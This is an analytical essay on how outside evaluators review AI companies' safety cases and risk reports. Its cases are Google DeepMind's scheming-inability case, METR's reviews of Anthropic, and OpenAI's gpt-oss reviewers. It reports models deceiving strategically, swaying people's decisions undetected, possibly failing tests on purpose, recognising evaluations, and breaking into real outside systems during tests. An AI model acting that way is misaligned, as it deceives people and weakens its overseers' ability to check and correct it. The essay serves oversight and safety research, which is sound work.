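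The second counter-case is about oversight. Google DeepMind had not said who would review the model's work, who could stop it or how quickly. Agents may produce more output than people can check, and many copies of one model can fail in the same way at once. Human reviewers also grow tired of alerts and tend to trust automated output. In one of Google DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions 35–56% of the time without detection. Oversight could also weaken over time if AI systems help write the software that later monitors them. This is the most damaging of the three counter-cases because so much of it comes from the company's own results and list of doubts.

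The third counter-case is that no set of tests on a finished model can justify deployment without evidence about the organisation behind it. The reviewers wanted to see:

- control over model versions, so that results for one version are not used for another
- independent checks on the testing software
- people with clear authority to veto a release
- competent safety staff in a culture that learns from incidents.

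Google DeepMind may, however, have had all four and left them out of a research paper. The reviewers also cite the researchers' own admissions that readers should take the human comparison scores "with a pinch of salt" and that some thresholds were "somewhat arbitrary". They think a good process would have caught these weaknesses. But criticising developers for what they admit may make them less open next time, and the reviewers themselves worried that published criticism could discourage companies from sharing safety cases.

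The team drew detailed diagrams for two of the counter-cases but left them out to save space, so readers can't challenge those arguments box by box the way the team challenged Google DeepMind's.

### Was the review fair?

Some of the findings depend on the team's choice to judge the case by the standard for a deployment decision. A paper that tries out a method doesn't need to describe who can veto a release or demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion. The missing support for the oversight premise and the overlap among the awareness tests are faults by either standard, because they affect whether the conclusion follows.

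Google DeepMind's later use of the argument also makes the stricter standard more reasonable. Outside testers found that the company's next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) called severe harm from this "very unlikely" because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. The report still described the approach as exploratory and set no explicit criteria for accepting the risk.

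The reviewers had their own biases. They set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, in order to counter the developer's bias, but none of their seven steps assigned anyone to defend the case. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, had also developed Assurance 2.0 with John Rushby. The review shows that a team using the method can find serious faults, but not that the method finds more than careful reading does, because no second team reviewed the same case another way.

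### What Google DeepMind did next

Google DeepMind does not appear to have publicly replied to the review or published a corrected version of the 2025 case. It kept using the tests for a while, and in November 2025 it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had solved three of the eleven awareness tests and one of four stealth tests.

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), published in February, the next version succeeded almost every time on three awareness tests, including Max Tokens, that no earlier model had solved consistently. The reviewers later argued that the tests measured much the same skill, which fits the sudden gain on several of them. The model was inconsistent on the other awareness tests and no better at stealth, so Google DeepMind judged that it was still below the alert threshold.

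On 17 April 2026, days before the review came out, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) replaced the exploratory category for misalignment with a defined capability level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches that level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from sensitive uses inside Google. In these assessments, it can consider the model's tendencies and the company's defences as well as the model's capabilities.

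The new level has almost the same definition as one that Google DeepMind previously associated with severe harm, but it belongs to a lower tier, for harm that is "significant but not severe". The framework requires a safety case only for the higher tier, so a model could reach the level that the 2025 case was about without the company having to write another.

By October 2026, the inability argument was one part of a larger assessment. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a long chapter on loss of control, which includes a broad risk assessment with its own scope and key assumptions, and a separate assessment of the model's alignment. The reviewers had asked for this kind of material. It is unclear whether their review had any influence, since other companies' reports and the models' growing abilities gave Google DeepMind other reasons to expand the assessment.

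### What another round could have settled

A second round would have resolved some findings quickly and left others open.

| Finding | What Google DeepMind could have supplied | Would it settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|
| The top-level claim covers more than scheming | A narrower claim | Yes |
| The paper does not contain the threat modelling it cites | The threat modelling | Only if it supports the premise |
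| Nobody has described the oversight | An account of who checks the model's work, and how often they catch planted faults | Largely, for a stated use |
| Nine awareness tests overlap | Tests of other kinds of awareness, across several sessions | Partly, after new research |
| The model may have failed on purpose | Results of serious attempts to draw out hidden ability | No, but the doubt would shrink |
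| Tests alone cannot show a very low chance of failure | A different argument, with controls that do not depend on the model's inability | Not without a new safety case |

The first three needed little or no new research on the model. If the company had answered them at the start, the reviewers could have spent more of their three months on the tests.

Google DeepMind could also have corrected the reviewers by pointing out that Knight Capital's loss was below their threshold and that nobody at either company had been trying to deceive anyone. The reviewers might then have cited the Société Générale case from the appendix, and the two sides could have discussed how much skill that trader needed. The answer would help show whether "top human-level" was the right level of stealth to test for.

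## What has happened when evaluators reviewed companies' own risk reports?

Google DeepMind and its reviewers never had a second round. Anthropic and METR have come closer to an iterative exchange, because METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports repeatedly since October 2025 and readers can check whether later reports address earlier criticism. Anthropic revised several reports while METR was reviewing them, and its August 2026 report uses a kind of evidence METR had asked for. But one revision did not resolve METR's main objection, and in November Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

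### The reports on sabotage and misalignment

In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. The company argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models and for future models within a stated scope. METR received drafts with and without Anthropic's redactions, along with other material, so it could check whether the public version would mislead readers. Both the report and the review went through several revisions before METR finished in late October.

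METR accepted the risk estimate but doubted parts of the argument and evidence. It also warned that its methods would not be reliable if a developer tried to game the review. It wanted outsiders to check a company's claims and also make their own assessments, perhaps starting from different threats. A few months later, METR did this in its pilot on AI agents inside four companies.

The next sabotage report covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of it, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later one. In its review of the March version, METR (2026) drew on five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public text, the company's answers to more than two dozen questions, and its own measurements of the length of tasks the model could complete.

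METR agreed that the risk was low but asked for deeper analysis. One concern was evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, which would let it behave well until the test is over. METR also thought Anthropic might have missed some misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic returned to the subject in August in its *Risk Report* (2026). The misalignment section bases its argument on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. It also lists four limitations, one of which is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. This matches METR's concern from March, but AI researchers were widely discussing evaluation awareness by August, so Anthropic might have listed it anyway.

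Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The increase probably has more to do with models becoming more capable than with METR's comments.

In October, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the August section for METR and described their review as "relatively lightweight". After feedback from Anthropic, they clarified some wording and improved part of their method but did not change any conclusions. Reviewers who have only the internal report can judge whether the eight claims together support the conclusion, but they can't check whether the company's monitoring works as described, which several of the claims depend on.

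Neither of METR's reviews of the August report covered the section on chemical and biological weapons. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in that section that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Readers therefore can't infer anything about the other sections from METR's approval of one.

### A case built on 16 answers

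METR's sharpest criticism was of a section in Anthropic's February 2026 report. In that section, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the argument relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

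In its review, published in May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and their framing may have affected the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

If Anthropic had picked the 16 respondents at random, and 17% of the whole staff thought the model could do a researcher's job, the chance that all 16 would say it could not would be 0.83 to the power of 16, or about 5%. Even a unanimous survey could therefore miss a sizeable minority. A bigger sample would reduce that risk but would not correct errors that most of the staff share. METR pointed to its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers estimated that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made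 them 19% slower.

METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which concentrated on full automation of AI research. AI could greatly speed up that research before it could fully automate it, and this could contribute to the same danger.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. By the time of the review, the model had been in public use for some time, METR had run its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research. The lack of public reports is weak evidence, since a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it, but METR's own tests are stronger. A board member who read only that METR "agreed with the conclusion" would not know that METR thought Anthropic's case had failed to establish it.

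METR updated its review to cover changes Anthropic planned to make to the report, but still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR advised readers to use the original review, which covered the report as first submitted. A miscounted answer could be corrected quickly during the exchange, but producing a better survey or a new line of evidence takes months.

The next report is therefore a better test of whether a review had any effect, and Anthropic's August report is the best sign in the series that one did. METR had asked for evidence that would give earlier warning of progress, and the August report discussed leading indicators of how much Anthropic's research had sped up. METR had also objected that the argument ignored acceleration short of full automation, and by August Anthropic had a threshold for such acceleration.

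This still doesn't prove that METR's review influenced Anthropic. Anthropic's 2025 safety policy already had a threshold for dramatic acceleration, so that idea did not come from the review. Anthropic also needed new evidence for its own reasons, since its best task-based tests had, according to ai.rud.is, saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

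### The revised threshold

Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets thresholds of AI ability that call for further precautions. In the 2025 version, the lower threshold for AI research was the ability to do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

Anthropic changed this in the version that took effect in July 2026. As Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains, Anthropic can now meet the threshold in either of two ways. It may have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or AI may have doubled the pace of progress, so that the company's models improve as much in one year as they would otherwise have improved in two. The doubling counts only under these conditions:

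- Anthropic observes the doubling or expects it.
- The pace is double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it is likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Comparing current progress with the fastest earlier progress makes the test stricter. Suppose Anthropic's models used to gain an average of 10 points a year on some index, with a best sustained stretch of 12 points a year, and now gain 20. That is double the average but only 1.67 times the best stretch, so the threshold has not been met.

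Anthropic made this change in July, and its August report assessed models as they stood on 15 July. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to modify their thresholds once they cross them. That suspicion is reasonable, and changing a threshold does make successive reports harder to compare. But a company that wanted to avoid its own threshold would hardly have let mere expectation count towards meeting it, and within four months of the change Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold on that basis.

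According to Zinner, once the threshold is met, Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic assessments of its models' alignment.

### The dispute over "not yet by a factor of 2"

By August, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

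METR also read the private version, where Anthropic was less sure. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true value could plausibly exceed 2 overall.

METR calculated from the figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, a year's work yields 23.6 months of ordinary progress, about eleven days short of the 24-month threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

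METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. It said only that it was plausible the models had crossed the early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not, so the two organizations were close on that question and differed more over what the public should have been told.

METR was right about the wording. Anthropic's sentence accurately stated its best estimate, which it had a reason to think was too high, but left out the company's own view that the true figure might be above 2. It is as if M's developer had estimated the worst possible loss at $985 million, admitted in private that it might exceed a billion, and told the board only that it was below a billion. The omission matters more for an early-warning threshold than for most thresholds, because an early warning is supposed to prompt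 action before anyone is certain.

Anthropic's own statements then changed quickly. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus for its planned public share sale. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

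| Period or model | Who judged it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 15 July | Anthropic, in public | Research is faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| Models of 15 July | Anthropic, in private | Just below 2, and plausibly above it |
| Models of 15 July | METR | They had plausibly crossed the threshold |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, 9 November | Anthropic | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
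| Progress across models, 10 November | Anthropic | Anthropic has met the threshold, on the basis of expectations |

The last two judgements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other about the company's research as a whole.

It is hard to say how much METR influenced the change. Its team had worked with Anthropic's data since August, and Anthropic had the right to redact METR's text, so Anthropic had probably read the findings before METR published them on 5 November. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to be frank about risks, and there had been three more months of progress since July.

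### What METR measured for itself

In November, METR commented on a report and also made its own assessment of how fast Anthropic was progressing. The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is about six person-months, compared with four for the outside review of Google DeepMind's case. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but METR did not ask to try those models itself.

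Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for well-specified tasks, meaning ones that people can define clearly and grade. METR said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index, devised by the research group Epoch AI, that combines the results of many tests. METR's central estimate was that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, METR obtained figures between 1.1 and 2.9. When it included models from every developer, the figure dropped to 1.4.

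The gap between 1.97 and 2 looks trivial next to these ranges. They also show that the result depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025, which makes any later pace look faster by comparison. So a doubling on METR's main measure does not automatically meet the policy's test, which also requires double the fastest earlier progress.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, was more definite. She wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. She had not seen the redacted evidence either, and she was describing the situation in the autumn, not on 15 July.

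METR also had to estimate how much of the speed-up came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. It thought other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR called that figure a guess, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. It may seem to contradict a doubling of progress, but Cotra shows why the two could fit together. A model improves through more training compute and through better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they have to improve by perhaps 2 to 3 times the old rate for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power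 for experiments. In a simple model that weights the two equally, the rate of discovery is

discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times the labour, and doubling it takes four times. Cotra adds that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so the figure needed today might be about ten. The model is rough, but it shows that a reviewer should neither treat the staff's answers as an estimate of the company's progress nor dismiss them for being so much larger.

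### From a veto to redactions

The terms on which METR worked changed a good deal in 2026.

| Review | What METR could use | What the company could control |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot in four companies, May | Internal models and non-public evidence | Each company approved which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control |
| Misalignment section, 20 October | Anthropic's internal report | Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part |
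| Automated-research section and assessment, 5 November | The private report, internal data and interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |
| Arrangement announced on 15 October | Access like an employee's | Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the conclusions |

Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* gives the terms of the pilot in four companies. In that pilot, Anthropic accepted a review over which it had no editorial control. Months later, it kept a veto over the misalignment review, so the terms did not loosen steadily from one review to the next.

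Under the October arrangement, six METR employees received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without a veto. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

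The November assessment shows that a company can withhold a lot even without a veto. Alongside its conclusions, METR published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. According to Zinner, the withheld material included forecasts for future models. Five days later, Anthropic based its announcement about the threshold on expectations for future models, so the public could not see the forecasts needed to judge it.

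METR's right to disclose redactions therefore mattered a great deal. Without it, readers might have thought that METR had no evidence beyond what was published, and had drawn a strong conclusion from one noisy index. Readers now know that METR had more evidence, but they still can't tell whether METR interpreted it correctly. METR itself noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

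In its October announcement, Anthropic justified keeping material back on the grounds that some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the November redactions. Brinsa reports that McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

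Anthropic's reason for withholding the material is partly about safety. If rapid AI research is dangerous, publishing how to do it would be reckless. But a company would also give this reason to protect its lead over competitors, and an outsider can't separate the two motives without seeing the material. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argued in September that the public should not have to depend on judgements it cannot examine. She points out that auditing works when people agree on what to measure, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An accountant can check a company's books in private because other accountants would apply much the same rules, but two AI evaluators who saw the same redacted evidence might reach different conclusions.

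As a partial remedy, Anthropic could show the redacted evidence to a second group of evaluators, who would judge it before hearing METR's conclusions. If they agreed with METR, readers would have more reason to trust the result, and Anthropic would not have to publish the details. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at the AI company Hugging Face, made a related point about the October arrangement. EconoTimes reported her view that access matters, but so do expertise and tests that others can repeat.

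### Is METR independent enough?

News organisations tend to assume METR is independent. When the November assessment came out, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) called METR "an independent monitoring group".

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators station in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR was too close to Anthropic and had too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR had.

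METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges compares this with financial auditing, where an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have a conflict of interest.

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, although it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. The lack of payment and Anthropic's rule against evaluators holding equity address financial conflicts of interest, but not friendships between evaluators and company staff or an evaluator's wish to be invited back.

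METR's record is the best evidence on whether these ties affect its findings. It told readers that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion, and in November it publicly criticised the company's wording on a sensitive subject. A reviewer influenced by such ties would probably have done neither. But METR accepted Anthropic's overall estimate of the risk in the pilot, in both of its spring reviews, and again in November. The risk may have been low each time. It is also possible that METR finds it easier to criticise an argument than to tell a company that its model is too dangerous to use. Whether that is true won't be clear until METR believes the risk is high and has to decide whether to say so.

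Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank supervisor can demand documents, and the bank cannot end the supervision. Brinsa reports that METR had better access than it expected in the autumn, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. It could also end the whole arrangement, although doing so would damage its reputation. Amodei's comparison with banking therefore holds for METR's access but not for its powers.

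It would help if someone other than Anthropic's management chose the reviewer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, could do this. According to thezvi, the Trust had the power to request an external review of the August report but had not used it. A review commissioned by the Trust would still take place inside Anthropic's structure, but the people choosing the reviewer would not be those whose job is to sell models.

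The objection about staffing is partly about money and time. Two and a half people were enough to examine one question about one company, but they could not have checked all 186 pages of the August report in the same depth. METR reviewed that report's misalignment section using only the document itself.

### What OpenAI did with its reviewers' advice

OpenAI handled outside advice differently in 2025, before it released the two gpt-oss models, which are open-weight, so anyone can download and retrain them. OpenAI cannot recall them if they turn out to be dangerous. It therefore retrained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, then tested how much harm a malicious user could do with it.

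Three outside parties reviewed this method: METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They read a draft of OpenAI's paper and some unpublished details, and had an hour to question its researchers. OpenAI reported in the model card, which it published with the models, that the reviewers had made 22 recommendations and that it had acted on 11. It acted on 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent, but only 2 of the other 10, which suggests that the reviewers' priorities had some effect.

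The changes included a new test of whether the model could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, with questions that it could not have seen in training. OpenAI also updated an old virology test and clarified what it assumed about attackers with few resources. It listed the three urgent recommendations that it had declined, with its reasons:

| Recommendation | OpenAI's reason for declining it |
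|---|---|
| Give the model many attempts, within a budget, in every test where it works as an agent | This had brought modest gains in the tests where OpenAI tried it, and extending it to the rest would take too much computing power |
| Drop ProtocolQA, an existing test on laboratory procedures, because a low score might be falsely reassuring | The test has limits but still gives useful information, and removing it would leave a gap |
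| Compare open and closed models only where testers had tried equally hard to bring out their abilities | OpenAI preferred to use the latest results it had for its closed models |

OpenAI produced these counts itself, and a company can "act on" a recommendation with a small edit. METR (2025) notes in a progress report that it published its own summary of its advice, so readers need not rely entirely on OpenAI's version. The reviewers also had much less access than METR had at Anthropic a year later, and they advised on a method but did not assess the final decision to release the models.

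But OpenAI's list makes the exchange easier to follow. To find out what Anthropic did with METR's request for leading indicators, a reader has to compare two long reports and guess at the connection. With OpenAI's list, a reader who thinks ProtocolQA is falsely reassuring can see that a reviewer raised the point, that OpenAI rejected it, and why. If someone later shows that the test missed a dangerous ability, OpenAI can't plausibly claim that nobody warned it.

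## Can review keep pace with model releases?

OpenAI's reviewers gave their advice before the gpt-oss models were released. METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report came much later in the life of the models they covered. The report described models as of 15 July. Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October, seven weeks after Anthropic released a more capable model. METR published its review of the section on automated research four days before the next model was released.

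| Document | Date of the version reviewed | Review finished or published | Weeks between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report | 20 August 2025 | Late October 2025 | About 10 |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 4 |
| February report, automated research | February 2026 | 8 May 2026 | At least 9 |
| August report, misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | About 10 |
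| August report, automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | About 12 |

Some of this time went into revision. Anthropic (2025) edited the pilot report in response to its reviewers, and METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report during its four-week review. A company may also see a reviewer's findings well before the public does. Still, a ten-week review is unlikely to finish before a release unless it starts long before the model is ready.

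### How many rounds fit between releases

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long technical report, with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview came out on 7 April. Mythos 5 followed in June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, an average of 72 days between the company's strongest models. The gaps are shorter if smaller models are counted, such as Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic (2026) added to its public summaries on 2 October. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3.1 Pro about three months after Gemini 3 Pro.

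The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took four person-months. Working full time, the six reviewers could have finished it in about 13 working days. An interval of 72 days has about 51 working days, enough for three such reviews with some time left over.

But the developer needs time to reply. If each reply takes three weeks, or 15 working days, then a reading, a reply and a second reading take 13 + 15 + 13 = 41 working days. A second reply would arrive on day 56, after the next release. A full-time team could therefore read the case twice and get one set of replies before that release, but M's review needed three rounds.

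Even this is generous, because it assumes the new model is ready for review on the day the previous one comes out. With a second team, the two teams could review alternate models, but the findings on any one model would not arrive sooner.

It may be better to review a period of time than every release. Anthropic publishes its risk reports every three to six months and covers individual releases in system cards. In its pilot at four companies, METR assessed a fixed window, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. Reviewing a period can cover models that a company uses internally and never releases, such as one that Anthropic calls Model 2, but a new model can arrive just after the window closes, as Mythos Preview did three weeks after the end of METR's.

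### Starting before the model is finished

A developer can send reviewers a preliminary safety case while still training or testing the model. The case would contain the scope, the argument and the planned tests, with blanks for the results. M's reviewer could have raised most of the challenges at this stage, including the undefined phrase "in time", the ban on installing software and the one-hour limit on attacks. Only the three successful overnight attacks required M itself. Google DeepMind's premise about human oversight didn't depend on any test of Gemini either, so reviewers could have questioned it months earlier.

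Starting the review early also lets the developer and reviewers agree on which test results would defeat a claim before either has seen them. If a challenge calls for a change to the system, the developer can make it before customers depend on the old design.

The drawback of reviewing early is that the evidence comes from an unfinished model. Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before using it widely inside the company. thezvi notes that the evidence for such a review comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints (versions saved during training). The review was much shorter than a full one and consisted mainly of discussions among key people. As a precaution, Anthropic first used Model 2 only in places with better controls.

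Some problems appear only once a model is in use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour alignment review that Anthropic carried out before using Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored use, and that it was hard to test long-running tasks on networked computers in such a short time.

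The institute concludes that companies should rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Under that arrangement, reviewers could approve one stage at a time. M might work for a single team for two weeks, and the reviewer would then read the logs and decide whether the evidence supported giving M to the next team. This gives reviewers better evidence than a preliminary case can, but it exposes one team to the risk.

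### Reviewing only what changed

Reviewers can also save time by approving an argument once and reusing it. Assurance 2.0 calls such a reusable argument a theory. A theory describes a safety method and the conditions under which the method works. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* mentions the hope that engineers could assemble much of a safety case from a library of theories. For M's guard program, the theory might be that a guard prevents large losses if every payment passes through it and the model can't alter it. The reviewer of the next model would check those two conditions without reviewing the general argument again. Google DeepMind's case cited no external theories for its reviewers to check.

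Cârlan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, propose a system for keeping a safety case up to date, using methods from self-driving cars. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer records, in a form that software can read, which claims depend on which evidence and which parts of the system.
2. The developer attaches measurable indicators to the claims, each with a threshold. For M, one indicator could be the share of staged attacks that staff catch.
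3. When part of the system changes or an indicator crosses its threshold, the software marks the affected claims and the claims that rest on them.
4. People then decide whether to keep the claims, gather new evidence or restrict the system.

By the end of the third round, M's case rested on three claims: that the guard blocks large transfers, that M cannot reach the guard, and that staff would catch an attempt in time. Which of these claims would need another review depends on what changes.

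| Change | Claims to review again | Claims that can stand |
|---|---|---|
| A more capable version of M | M cannot reach the guard; staff would catch an attempt in time | The guard blocks large transfers |
| Half as many staff watching M | Staff would catch an attempt in time | Both claims about the guard |
| Higher company payment limits | The guard blocks large transfers; staff would catch an attempt in time | M cannot reach the guard |

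An inability argument benefits least from this approach. When a new model is more capable, reviewers have to reassess every claim about what it cannot do, and those claims make up most of the case. Controls that work the same way regardless of how capable the model is need less new review, so a developer that frequently releases models has a practical reason to rely on them.

In its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind assumed that if a model stayed below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular tests would stay below the more serious capability level. This assumption has the same weakness as the safety case's fixed four-month period, because a model's abilities can jump between tests. Anthropic's update on Mythos Preview came closer to the triggers that the outside reviewers had recommended, because it listed observations that could change the company's assessment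 of alignment risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) describes the alignment section for Mythos 5.2 as a "delta", a statement of what had changed.

Small changes can add up without any of them prompting a full review. If each release raises a risk by 20% and reviewers compare it only with the previous one, each increase may look minor, but after four releases the risk has doubled (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Reviewers should therefore compare each model with the last one that received a full review.

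An omission in the original case is harder to catch, because when something the case never mentioned goes wrong, no claim is marked for review. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people could use, had an eleven-month gap in screening for biological weapons. Anthropic later wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anyone who updated that report claim by claim would have repeated the omission. Anthropic has since raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Occasional full reviews are still necessary, preferably by people who did not work on the updates.

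### What language models can do

Some review work is clerical. On 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected the executive summary of its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had described the alignment risk as "low" while the relevant section said "very low". A language model could check a long document for contradictions like this in minutes.

In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could handle more of the review. They turned established criteria for reviewing assurance cases into formal rules that link each criterion to the faults that violate it and to possible repairs, then used the rules to write prompts. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) then reviewed several cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. The researchers measured how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were, and sorted the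 models' strengths and mistakes by topic.

Most of the models did relatively well, with DeepSeek-R1 first and GPT-4.1 second. But they sometimes invented facts or wrote comments too general to help the case's authors, and Yu and colleagues concluded that people still had to refine the reviews. All four models are far behind those of late 2026, which may make fewer of these mistakes. Even with better models, the measurements would still not show whether a review found the worst fault in a case, because a review can be coherent, useful and informative and still miss it. To measure that, researchers would need to plant known faults and count how many each model found.

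Other researchers have used models only to suggest defeaters, which is easier because people can discard the bad ones. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and colleagues (2024) tried this on two systems and reported that the models found both defeaters that experts already knew about and plausible new ones. Checking a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes, and a good suggestion may reveal a gap that nobody had noticed. But reviewers may miss the good suggestions if there are hundreds of weak ones.

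Barrett and colleagues used a language model to estimate how likely particular defeaters were to be correct. They adapted the Delphi method, in which experts make separate estimates, read one another's reasons and then revise. The model played all the experts. They wanted the estimates to be reproducible and the reasoning behind them open to inspection, which is difficult with a panel of people.

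Reproducible estimates can all be wrong in the same way, however. If n estimates vary equally and each pair has correlation ρ, averaging them is only as good as averaging this many independent estimates:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, the fifty simulated experts would be equivalent to about two independent experts (50/25.5). The true correlation is unknown, but copies of one model probably share many of the same errors. Using several different models would help more than adding copies.

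Models are most clearly useful when there is too much evidence for people to read. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic's staff found them in August while collecting files for METR, and they contained a fourth incident.

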